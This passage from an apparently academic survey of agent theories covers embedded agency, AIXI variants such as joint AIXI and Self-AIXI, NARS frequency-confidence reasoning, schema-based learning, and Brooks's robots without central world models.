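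The most serious loss concerns knowledge. AIXI starts from a general prior and learns about its environment from percepts, but here the designers need $\rho$ before they can compare any two programs. Orseau and Ring admitted that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that their framework has no equation for computing $\rho$, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. The framework also doesn't restrict how the $l$ bits store the agent's knowledge.

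An agent that treats its own future versions as ordinary parts of the environment can also reason badly about them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a naive agent in their logical model can put off an important task forever. For instance, the robot might leave a parcel undelivered today because it can prove that tomorrow's robot will deliver it, and tomorrow's robot could reason in the same way. Orseau and Ring avoid the issue by scoring each program on its results. The best program then handles self-reference as well as its environment requires, but the definition does not show how.

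### Soares's two problems

Soares (2015) objected in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that $\rho$ must already contain the designers' beliefs about the world. He wanted a precise statement of what an agent inside the world has to learn, but found that nobody could yet write one.

Soares's first problem, naturalized induction, is how an agent can learn about a universe that computes it. When a predictor is outside its environment, the universal prior specifies the possible environments and their weights, and the predictor is scored by the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. Soares could not say which programs count as containing an agent that is inside its environment, or how to define simplicity for possible universes. It is also unclear how to score such an agent if it builds new sensors or makes its surroundings easier to predict.

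Limiting the size of a predictor's hypotheses can exclude every universe that contains the predictor. A predictor that considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps per turn may need a thousand times $t$ steps to compare a thousand of them. Any universe that contains this predictor must therefore run for more than $t$ steps per turn, so it is not among the hypotheses, and the predictor, as Soares put it, "would assign zero probability to its own existence."

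The second problem is how such an agent can act to achieve goals, which Soares illustrated with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X opens the whole box, but to find X the agent has to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to undo. The box also has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot.

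No environment in AIXI's mixture can represent this game, because the environments are programs that receive only the agent's action and not the computation that led to it. A robot that already has the code for X in memory can open the box without heating up and earn 10, while one that calculates the code on the spot takes the same action and earns 0. The same behaviour therefore earns different rewards, which counts against the usual argument that a theory of ideal agents can ignore the form of knowledge because equal behaviour deserves equal credit.

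### Smaller than the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside her environment, so she is smaller than it and can't store even one exact hypothesis about it. The robot's computer has the same limit, since an exact model of the building would have to include the computer's entire memory as well as the rest of the building.

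Without an exact hypothesis, Emmy has no guarantee that her errors will eventually disappear. MC-AIXI-CTW had no such guarantee either when its suffix trees were too shallow. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this limit for an automaton inside an environment that can simulate any algorithm. The number of internal states the automaton has limits its capacity, and therefore the behaviour it can produce.

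MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects to AIXI because embedded agents face problems that AIXI doesn't have even in idealised form, not because nobody can run it. A theory that is impossible to run may still explain something. A commenter went further and doubted that any theory of this type could guide real agents. Under such a theory, an agent should search all practical strategies and follow the best, but that search is not itself a practical strategy. Any averaging over hypotheses that a real machine can carry out already happens inside one of the programs being searched. On this view, a strong chess player doesn't approximate the rule of consulting every possible player and weighting their advice by past success, even if the rule would produce the same moves.

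Another commenter replied that a complete search of chess is also impossible, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the position. MC-AIXI-CTW supports this reply, because its designers built a working agent by simplifying AIXI's mixture and search. But a chess program never has to predict whether its next move will crush the computer it runs on, so success at chess is no evidence that the same method will work for Emmy.

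### Treating actions as data

The most direct repair is to let AIXI's programs print the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, noted that researchers usually assumed this would fail, without proving it. They called the resulting agent joint AIXI. If $h$ is the history and $\xi_U$ is the universal prior over whole sequences of actions and percepts, joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

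$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

Joint AIXI's own actions change the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In one, the left door is locked and the robot has a 90% chance of pushing it. In the other, the door is unlocked and the chance is 10%. When joint AIXI evaluates pushing the left door, it treats the push as evidence for the first program and puts the probability that the door is locked at 90%. AIXI would put it at 50%. Philosophers call joint AIXI's approach evidential decision theory because it judges an action by everything the action indicates, while causal decision theory considers only what the action causes.

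Wyeth and Hutter tested this mixture on an environment that simply repeats the agent's last action as its percept. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability the joint mixture gives to the next percept matching the action does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole record of percepts falls to zero. AIXI's mixture learns the rule whatever the actions are. However, an adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and the sequence has to be incomputable. The theorem therefore shows a fault in the mixture, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

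Rescaling the probabilities removes part of the fault. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Dividing them by their total lets the mixture eventually predict every deterministic environment correctly, even against an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments. Rescaling also affects the anvil problem, because the missing probability was the mixture's estimate that the interaction would end. The rescaled mixture learns better, but it assigns zero probability to the interaction ending.

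Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI, an earlier proposal from MIRI researchers, neatly resolves these problems. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. If AIXI and its hypotheses can both consult a reflective oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so a hypothesis can include the agent's own policy. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an algorithm can approximate the agent. Wyeth and Hutter see a serious limitation in reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. For the same reason, the theory doesn't account for a computer that overheats. They thought Orseau and Ring's proposal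 made too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, used self-prediction for a different purpose, to avoid AIXI's exhaustive planning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture over environments $\nu$ and a second mixture over policies $\pi$ that it might itself be following. It chooses the action with the highest value of

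$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the reward it can expect in environment $\nu$ if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The weights $\omega$ and $w$ change as the agent sees its own actions and its percepts.

The three-program example from the section on AIXI shows how this works. A push on the left has failed, two cycles remain, and programs B and C are equally likely. The robot considers two policies for itself, also equally likely. One always pushes left, and the other switches doors after a failure and stays after a success. If the robot pushes right now, it expects a reward of 1 under the first policy and 1.5 under the second, an average of 1.25. Pushing left is worth 0.5 under either policy. The robot therefore pushes right, as AIXI would, without searching for the best final push. This choice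 rules out the policy of always pushing left, so the robot's estimate of the reward from pushing right rises to 1.5, the same as AIXI's. Ordinary planning discards its calculations after every cycle, but Self-AIXI keeps some of the results as knowledge about itself.

In tests of small working versions, Self-AIXI did better than a comparable version of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. Catt and colleagues also proved that its expected performance converges to AIXI's, but the proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, and it relies on a further condition that they conjectured holds but did not prove. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, which makes it possible to satisfy the first assumption. *A Model-Free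 Universal AI* (February 2026) repeats Wyeth's objection that some of the assumptions are unjustified. It proposes that Self-AIXI should occasionally act at random, and outlines a proof that this version becomes nearly optimal without those assumptions.

Random actions also address a trap that *Embedded Agency* describes, the five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows its own source code can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable when a proof of it would make it true, so an agent that searches for this proof long enough finds it and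 takes the five.

An agent that sometimes tries each action can learn what the ten is worth, but the same habit will eventually kill a robot that can push the anvil. If the robot picks at random among four actions in 1% of cycles, and one of the four is to push the anvil, it has about a 92% chance of doing so within 1,000 cycles. Catt and colleagues mention a related result that agents meeting certain stronger standards of optimality die with certainty.

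### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its designers consider this an advantage for safety, since people can examine the self-model by itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of belief in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agents' hypotheses is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so evidence about one can change beliefs about the other.

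They were mainly interested in worlds with several learning agents. If two agents predict each other, each has to predict the other's predictions of itself, and so on without end. Reflective oracles again make such mutual prediction possible. They allow the set of hypotheses to include the universe the agents are actually in, a condition called a grain of truth, and they make the agents' predictions of one another consistent.

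The preference for short programs makes similarity between agents more likely. Suppose a second robot appears and each robot runs a 30-bit control program. If the two programs were independent, the chance that they were identical would be about one in a billion. But a description of the universe can reuse the first robot's program with, say, 5 bits of instructions. That takes 25 fewer bits than specifying a second program, and it raises the chance of an exact copy to about 3%. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

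This can change what the agent does. Suppose two robots in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other robot does, so causal decision theory recommends it. An evidential agent that gives probability $p$ to the other robot making the same choice expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5-4p$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 5/7. For an exact copy, $p$ is 1. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents approach a form of equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, the same weakness AIXI has with the dogmatic prior.

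### What a self-model adds

An agent with a self-model can favour hypotheses that explain its own behaviour. In AIXI's mixture, a program gains no weight by simulating the computer under the shelf, because the actions are given. In a joint mixture, which also predicts actions, that program could predict the robot's pushes. Over 1,000 cycles, a program that predicts every push gains a factor of $2^{1000}$ in weight over one that treats each push as a coin toss, so a physical model of the computer can be hundreds of bits longer and still outweigh the coin-toss program. Since that model also includes the shelf, it could predict that the robot will stop acting if the anvil falls.

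However, a program that contains only the robot's decision rule, with no computer, predicts the same 1,000 pushes and is probably shorter. The two programs' predictions differ only after the fall. Self-AIXI's policies all leave out the computer, since they describe what the agent does and not the machinery that makes it act. Meulemans and colleagues' universes can include the computer or leave it out, and the prior may well give more weight to the wrong kind, which leaves it out.

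How detailed an agent's model should be is another open question. To avoid the anvil, the robot can model its computer as a fragile box. In the Heating Up game, it has to model the same computer as a source of heat, and to predict its own next push, it needs a model closer to a program. *Embedded Agency* lists moving between such models of one world as an unsolved problem, and a small agent can't solve it by modelling everything at the finest level.

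The robot also has to find itself in its model. If the corridor had two identical computers, with the anvil above one of them, the robot could not tell from even a perfect floor plan which one it runs on. Bensinger uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a belief that connects a physical process to the agent's own experience. AIXI instead has a fixed rule that its percepts are whatever a program prints on its output tape, so it cannot be uncertain about which computer is its own.

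## NARS and schema-based learning: knowledge held in explicit units

A robot that models its computer both as a fragile box and as a source of heat would benefit from being able to correct one model without disturbing the other. AIXI can't do this, because each program in its mixture describes the whole environment, and a single wrongly predicted percept eliminates the entire program. Two research programmes instead represent knowledge in separate units. In Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), the units are statements that carry a measure of the evidence for them. In schema-based learning, which grew out of Michael Arbib's work on brains, they are small models that each cover one kind of interaction.

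### Frequency and confidence

Wang built NARS on the assumption that knowledge and resources are always insufficient. The *NAL Specification*, which describes the system's logic, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working under that condition. The system has limited memory and has to answer questions in the time available, and new evidence can change any of its beliefs.

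The simplest statement in NARS has the form $S\to P$, meaning that $S$ is a kind of $P$, as in "oak doors are things that stick". Wang first defined such statements for an idealised system, which *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) summarises. That system starts with a finite set of statements $K$ and adds everything that follows from them to get a larger set $K^*$. A statement is true if it belongs to $K^*$ and false otherwise. In NARS, new statements keep arriving and there is no time to work out $K^*$, so two numbers replace true and false. If $w$ pieces of evidence bear on a statement and $w^+$ of them support it, its frequency and confidence are

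$$f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+1}.$$

Confidence rises with the amount of evidence but never reaches 1. The 1 in the denominator is a setting, usually written $k$. *NARS as an AGI* explains it as a fixed horizon, where confidence is the ratio of the evidence so far to the total after $k$ more pieces. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) describes an early version of the system that used $k=2$.

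Suppose the delivery robot has pushed the left door four times and it opened three times. The statement that the left door opens then has the value (0.75, 0.80). A second robot pushes it twice and fails both times, which gives (0, 0.67). To pool the two beliefs, NARS uses $w=c/(1-c)$ to recover the amount of evidence from each confidence, which gives 4 and 2. The total is three successes in six pushes, or (0.50, 0.86), so the frequency is lower than the first robot's and the confidence is higher than either robot's. NARS doesn't need the robots' logs to calculate this. Pooling is valid only if the two sets of evidence don't overlap, so NARS also records which inputs each belief came from. If two beliefs share an input, it keeps the one with more confidence instead of pooling them.

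Wang (2011) argued that representing any belief open to new evidence takes at least two numbers. A single value of 0.75 could come from 3 successes in 4 attempts or from 300 in 400. Two more failures should lower the first to 0.50 but the second only to 0.746.

*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), a comparison with a probabilistic logic, describes the rules of NARS as a way to generalise from experience without assuming prior probabilities. AIXI can't choose its first action without a prior, so the contrast looks sharp. It is less sharp when NARS has to act. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a language for programming NARS agents, bases their decisions on a single number called the expectation. The standard formula for it works out as

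$$c\left(f-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12=\frac{w^++\frac12}{w+1}.$$

The right-hand side is the same estimate that MC-AIXI-CTW uses in the leaves of its suffix trees. Statisticians derive it from a particular prior over how often the door opens. Setting $k=2$ instead gives the estimate derived from a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. In decisions of this kind, choosing $k$ therefore has the same effect as choosing a prior, even though NARS has no explicit prior.

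More importantly, a suffix tree attaches its counts to a pattern of recent bits, while NARS attaches them to named terms and can therefore use them when evaluating any other statement about those terms. For example, suppose the robot believes that the left door is oak and that it sticks, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. NARS can infer by induction that oak doors stick. The inference counts as $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ of a piece of evidence, so its confidence is only 0.45. A second oak door that sticks raises this to 0.62. NARS can then conclude, with a confidence of 0.56, that an oak door it has never pushed will stick too.

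### Priorities and forgetting

NARS can't draw every possible conclusion, so it has to choose which ones to draw. It stores each belief with the concepts it mentions, and two beliefs can combine only if they share a term, so each step of inference involves a small part of the memory. Wang (2012) calls the storage structure a bag in *Non-Axiomatic Logic*. Every item in a bag has a priority, and NARS picks items at random, favouring those with high priority. If "door", "parcel" and "lift" have priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance of being picked is proportional to priority, NARS will work on doors in about 60 of the next 100 steps and on lifts in about 10.

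Priorities decline unless new input or a useful result renews them, so a neglected concept comes up less and less often. When the bag is full, NARS deletes the items with the lowest priority. *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (2009) points out a practical advantage of this arrangement: when computing power runs short, the system reaches fewer conclusions but doesn't break. AIXItl, in contrast, can't take its first action until it has finished searching for proofs.

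The two numbers, frequency and confidence, can't preserve the order of events. In the example of the lock that changes doors every night, the robot has found the left door locked on two of five mornings, so "the left door is locked" has the value (0.40, 0.83). More mornings will raise the confidence, but the frequency still won't predict which door is locked. The statement "if the left door was locked yesterday, the right one is locked today" has been correct both times it applied, which gives (1, 0.67). It predicts perfectly, but its confidence is lower. NARS can express this second statement, since the seventh and eighth of its logic's nine levels deal with time and goals. But confidence measures how much evidence a statement has. It doesn't measure whether the statement was the right one to collect evidence for.

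### Wang's objection to AIXI

By the definition in the *NAL Specification*, AIXI isn't intelligent, because it has unlimited time and memory and so never has to decide what to work on or what to forget. This objection would hold even if someone could build AIXI. If intelligence is essentially the management of scarce resources, AIXI leaves out what a designer needs to model, and cutting it down to fit a real computer is the wrong way to start.

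Defenders of universal agents can reply that Wang's definition specifies the conditions under which a system must adapt, but not how well it must adapt. AIXI provides a standard, and MC-AIXI-CTW has a bound on its prediction errors partly because its designers could compare it with one. Wang adopted the assumptions behind NARS's formulas for conceptual reasons, and the formulas have no comparable performance guarantee. Wang also used an idealisation, a system that knows all of $K^*$. NARS doesn't run or approximate that system, as *Anti-Goal Reasoning* makes clear, because that system serves only to define what the statements mean. But a defender of AIXI can claim the same limited role for AIXI.

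The dispute is hardest to settle where computation itself has consequences, as in Soares's Heating Up game. AIXI's mixture can't represent that game, which supports Wang's claim that a theory should include limited resources from the beginning. But this doesn't show that NARS has the right theory of limited resources, since an agent that picks its thoughts by priority could also overheat its computer.

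Wang and his colleagues have built a series of working systems. *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)* describes a small program that demonstrates deduction, induction, analogy, belief revision and the formation of new concepts, and lets users inspect its internal workings. In 2016 Patrick Hammer, Tony Lofthouse and Wang described an open-source version, OpenNARS 1.7.0, in a paper included in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*. Hammer and other developers have also connected a later version, OpenNARS for Applications, to small mobile robots. The software in *DriftScript* makes decisions the way that version does, but the paper leaves out the ninth level of the logic, in which a system monitors itself. These systems show that the mechanisms run on ordinary hardware. Testing whether explicit statements with two numbers are a better form of knowledge would require comparing NARS with a rival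 such as MC-AIXI-CTW on the same problems with the same computing time.

### Schemas in frogs and toads

Arbib introduced schemas in 1972 to describe the brain's internal models of the world. *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (Corbacho, 2016) defines a schema as having a name, input and output ports, some variables and a rule for computing its output. In a model of a frog, one schema might recognise prey and another turn the body.

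The most important kind is the predictive schema, which links a cause to an effect. It forecasts the next output of an effect schema $x$ from its present output $o^x$, the output $o^y$ of a cause schema, and any relevant context $o^v$:

$$\hat o^{x}_{t+1}=M(o^x_t,\,o^y_t,\,o^v_t;\,W).$$

The agent adjusts the parameters $W$ to reduce the difference between the forecast and what happens. Each predictive schema has a dual schema, which works backward from a desired effect to the cause that will produce it. A goal schema specifies the desired effect.

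Suppose the delivery robot gets an arm, and a motor command of 10 turns a door handle by 10 degrees. Then the motor weakens, and the same command turns the handle by only 5. The predictive schema had forecast 10 degrees, so it halves its estimate of how far each unit of command turns the handle. The dual schema uses the new estimate and sends a command of 20 to turn it 10 degrees. The robot detects the fault without a reward, and the schema that recognises doors doesn't change.

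The body has a larger part here than in AIXI, because it supplies some of the goals. Corbacho models hunger and other drives with an equation from Arbib and Israel Lieblich. For a drive of strength $d$ with a maximum of $d_{\max}$, it says that

$$d_{t+1}=d_t+\alpha(d_{\max}-d_t)-a\,d_t+I(d_{\max}-d_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which the drive grows by itself, $a$ is the relief from eating, and $I$ is the incentive from the sight or smell of food. If a frog's hunger is 0.5 out of 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, its hunger rises to 0.55 with no food around, and to 0.65 if the sight of a worm provides an incentive of 0.2.

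Corbacho draws his evidence from two kinds of experiment. In the first, a frog that sees a worm behind a fence 10 cm wide goes around it without training. When the fence is 20 cm wide, the frog at first goes straight ahead and repeatedly pushes against it, but after several trials it goes around immediately. In the second, researchers cut the hypoglossal nerve, which runs to the tongue. Toads then lunged at prey without opening their mouths, and their success rate fell from nearly 100% to zero before returning to 100% within five to six weeks. Of three toads, one first opened its mouth on the day of surgery, another on the third day and the last on the fifth.

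A toad that fails to open its mouth gets no food, so it has no reward to learn from. Corbacho argues that one of the few workable explanations for its recovery is that the toad expects its mouth to open and learns when it doesn't. *Schema-based learning of adaptable and flexible prey-catching in anurans II*, by Corbacho, Nishikawa and colleagues, models this recovery and shows that schemas could account for it. The model is weaker evidence that toads have schemas, because the researchers knew how the toads behaved before they built it. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019) extends the approach beyond frogs and toads, to navigation and to an artificial system that has to rebuild its ability to reach and grip after damage.

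### Five steps from reinforcement learning

In the working paper that also analyses AIXI, De los Riscos and colleagues reach schema-based learning by removing restrictions from reinforcement learning. They describe a standard reinforcement learner as keeping everything it has learned in one undivided set of parameters. Causal reinforcement learning splits this into a policy and a causal model, which the agent can use to work out what an action would change. The five steps to schema-based learning start from causal reinforcement learning.

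The first step divides the agent's inputs and outputs into separate variables. If the delivery robot observes ten yes-or-no facts as a single block, a table of what to expect has 1,024 rows. A model of the left door that depends on only two of those facts needs four rows. The second step replaces the single causal model and policy with a collection of each. The agent selects the ones it needs in a given cycle and adds new ones to the collections.

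In the third step, several "cognitive modules" replace the agent's single learning procedure, for instance one for choosing actions and one for discovering causes. The situation determines which modules run. The fourth step adds a memory of past experience that the modules can use at any time, so the agent no longer has to learn at the moment it acts. The robot could, for example, learn from yesterday's pushes while its battery charges.

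The last step puts a body between the environment and the mind. The body turns raw sensor signals into structured observations, such as "left door, closed", and turns decisions into motor commands. In a companion draft, *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) explain that this separation would let the same mind run in different bodies. The body is therefore a converter, much like Hutter's channels, whereas in the frog models it also got hungry.

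Most lasting knowledge in this design is in the schemas, and the memory mainly helps the agent find and combine them. The five types of schema are for perception, movement, prediction, reward and abstraction. The agent can change its collection of schemas with eight operations.

| Operation | Effect | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Builds a schema from stored experience | A first model of the new lift |
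| Delete | Removes a schema from the collection | Dropping the model of a door that builders have bricked up |
| Combine | Joins two schemas, side by side or in order | Go to the door, then push |
| Encapsulate | Forms a general schema that covers two specific ones | "Heavy door", from the oak door and the fire door |
| Refine | Makes a schema more specific | Separate models of the oak door in wet and dry weather |
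| Contextualise | Makes a schema active only under certain conditions | Push harder, but only when it is raining |
| Update | Changes a schema's parameters | Lowering the estimate of how often a door opens |
| Select | Picks a schema from the collection | Choosing the lift model on arriving at the lift |

Two further operations file new schemas in the collection and new experience in the memory.

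The 2026 working paper presents a framework but no experiments. Its appendix states theorems but doesn't prove them, and its authors list the proofs as a task for the near future. The companion draft gives algebraic laws for the operations, also mostly unproved, and at least one is wrong as stated. According to this law, adding a schema and then deleting it returns the original collection. But if the collection is {A, B}, adding B changes nothing, by another of the draft's laws, and deleting B then leaves only A. The draft also works through a module for value iteration, a standard method for calculating each state's long-term reward, but its authors call the convergence result exploratory. They describe abilities such as learning concepts and discovering hidden variables as targets for future development.

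### Local learning and reuse

De los Riscos and colleagues claim that an agent with separate schemas can learn something new without damaging what it already knows. Neural networks often fail at this, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An update that changes only the active schemas leaves the inactive ones as they were. They accept that this may reduce forgetting but doesn't by itself prevent it, and there are at least three reasons for caution.

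The agent has to know which schema to correct. When a door stays shut, the fault may lie in the robot's model of the lock, the door or its own arm. Correcting the wrong one still does damage, though only locally.

Reuse also makes isolation harder. If ten of the robot's routines share one schema for pushing, an improvement made at the oak door affects all ten, and so does a mistake. The robot could avoid this by keeping a separate copy for each routine, but then it would have to learn each improvement ten times.

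The third difficulty is that a local update helps only if knowledge is divided into the right units. De los Riscos and colleagues compare two doctors who follow the same routine with every patient. A treatment that used to work for 80% of patients now works for 60%. One doctor lowers the estimate, while the other suspects that two diseases share the same symptoms and splits the diagnosis. If a quarter of the patients had a new disease that the treatment never helps, and it still worked for 80% of the rest, the overall success rate would be exactly 60%. The first doctor would then miss the new disease by only lowering the estimate.

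The NARS revision earlier in this section may contain the same mistake. Suppose the first robot pushed the oak door on dry days and the second pushed it in the rain, when the wood had swollen. The pooled value of (0.50, 0.86) then describes neither kind of day. The counting rule from the suffix trees gives the six results a probability of 5/1,024 with one set of counts and 15/1,024 with separate counts for wet and dry days, so the six pushes favour the split by three to one. NARS can hold separate statements about wet and dry days, and schema-based learning has an operation for making the split, but neither the truth values nor the list of operations includes a test for when a split is worth making. The code-length criteria from the section on learned features provide that test.

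Simulations provide some evidence that schemas can be reused. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) tested an artificial agent on a task that Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues had given to rodents. The animal has to visit four places, A, B, C and D, in a repeating loop, and the places change with each problem. An animal that has learned the loop as a schema should go straight back to A the first time it finds D, even though nothing has yet rewarded that move. Rodents soon do this, and the simulated agent also generalised quickly. This supports the reuse of one kind of structure across problems that share it exactly. But a robot that has learned about doors and then encounters a lift must first work out which of its schemas apply.

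### Who chooses the units

The designers of an explicit system have to choose its first units, and a poor choice may limit the system permanently. Wang's *Experience-Grounded Semantics* partly addresses this problem by defining a term's meaning as its relations with other terms in the system's experience. The label "door" therefore doesn't fix what a robot believes about doors, and a robot that found them all bricked up would come to mean something different by the word. NARS can also build compound terms such as "wet oak door", but only from terms it already has. If the camera software reports doors and people but never lamps, the robot can't combine its terms to represent that the lamp shows which door is locked. The handwritten predicates of Φ-AIXI-CTW had the same limit.

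Schema-based learning also relies so far on structures supplied in advance. The agent starts with a set of primitive schemas, and the companion draft says that the modules, memories and internal schemas are for now "assumed to be given". The draft describes letting the agent reorganise them itself as a central research direction.

An older schema learner, by Gary Drescher, went further by inventing items for conditions it couldn't sense. *Goal-independent Learning* explains that each of the learner's sensory items, by contrast, is a single bit chosen in advance. Suppose pushing the left door fails on most days, but once it has succeeded on a given day, it keeps succeeding that day. The learner can create an item for whatever makes the push work, in effect inventing "the left door is unlocked" without being given the idea. AIXI's programs can also represent such a hidden condition, but only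 as part of a model that also covers everything else.

Even this learner depended on its designer's decision to have it look for the causes of a change only in the last action taken. If a door opened two cycles after the robot pressed a button, the learner would not count the button press as a cause.

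## Robots that act without a central model of the world

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that researchers do the hardest part of a program's work when they choose what it will represent. His example was a program that knows people can sit or stand on chairs. If a hungry person is in a room with a chair and some bananas just out of reach, the program can work out that the person should stand on the chair. But a researcher has already picked out the two facts about chairs that matter from everything a camera would record. Brooks considered this abstraction the essence of intelligence, and thought the search for a solution that follows was fairly easy.

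Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old and insects about 450 million, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing well enough to survive must be the hard problem, and that reasoning is simple once a creature can do both. His robots are better evidence for this view than the timeline, which is weak evidence because evolution wasn't directed toward reasoning and the delay may have had other causes.

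### Layers of control

In a conventional robot of the time, one program built a model of the room from the sensor readings, another searched the model for a plan, and a third carried out the plan. In Brooks's subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. A higher layer can override a lower one's signals, but the lower layer still works if the higher one fails.

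*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Brooks's first robot, Allen, which measured distances with sonar. In Allen's lowest layer, each echo acted as a push away from the object that caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. A desk 1 metre ahead would push Allen backwards with a strength of 1, while a wall 2 metres to the left would push it to the right with a strength of 1/4. With only this layer, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then move away.

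The second layer chooses a random heading every ten seconds or so and adds it to the pushes. If the heading is straight ahead with a strength of 2, the sum is 1 forward and 1/4 to the right, and Allen veers about 14 degrees to the right. If the desk is only half a metre away, its push rises to 4 and Allen backs away. The third layer looks for distant open space and replaces the random heading with one that leads there. It tracks the robot's progress by how far the wheels have turned, because the lower layers keep pushing Allen off course.

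Allen can cross the room this way without storing the desk's position. If someone moves the desk, the next echoes come from its new position, and Allen has no map to correct. Brooks advised using the world as its own model. But Allen can enter the same dead end repeatedly, because these layers don't record where it has been.

Another robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from desks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One module found a can with a laser and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's module monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, and the arm then pulled back. A person could therefore put a can into Herbert's hand, and Herbert would take it away like any other.

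Herbert's stopped wheels served as a record that it had arrived, much as the delivery robot's parking place served as a record of which door had opened. The arm didn't need the can's coordinates, because driving up to the desk had brought the can within reach. Herbert therefore didn't have to build and update a shared description of the scene. However, its wheels could also stop for other reasons, and the arm could then reach for a can that wasn't there.

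### Which representations Brooks rejected

Brooks's robots had internal state, such as timers and stored numbers, and he didn't deny it. He rejected a central model that every part of the robot consults. He also rejected symbols with meanings of their own, such as "desk" or "can", that a general reasoning program could combine. The modules in his robots pass numbers to one another, but an observer can interpret a number only by looking at the state of both the sender and the receiver. Brooks accepted that someone could define a mapping under which the numbers and the wiring encode a representation. (A theorem in a later section attributes models to agents in a similar way, and some of those models may be trivial.)

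Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, based his approach on situatedness and embodiment. A situated robot responds to what it senses instead of to a description of the world, and an embodied robot has a physical body whose actions change what it senses next. He also argued that the architecture of ordinary computers had influenced researchers' models of thought, although animal intelligence works quite differently.

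*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), a reply to Brooks in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with things in the world, such as edges and hand movements. If that is enough for representation, the robots are full of representations. Kirsh therefore took Brooks to be arguing against symbolic representations specifically, which a system can combine into new ones whose meaning depends on their parts.

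Kirsh also distinguished symbols from intermediate results such as a depth map, which gives the distance to each visible point. A depth map is explicit, but a vision system may use it for only one stage of processing. Brooks tried to avoid general-purpose results of this kind as well as symbols. His modules took samples of perhaps 10 or 20 bits, each for a particular task. His position was therefore stricter than a ban on symbols, but it still allowed signals that carry information.

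### The steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a signal can vary with something in the world without representing it. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he described two ways to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. A computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and adjust the steam valve. James Watt's governor instead has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve.

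If the spindle turns steadily at $\omega$ radians per second, arms of length $l$ settle at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, where

$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{l\,\omega^2}$$

and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With half-metre arms, one turn per second gives an angle of about 60 degrees, and a speed one-sixth higher gives about 69. But while the speed is changing, the angle lags behind it, and the angle is itself changing the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thought this continuous mutual influence was too subtle to describe as one thing representing another.

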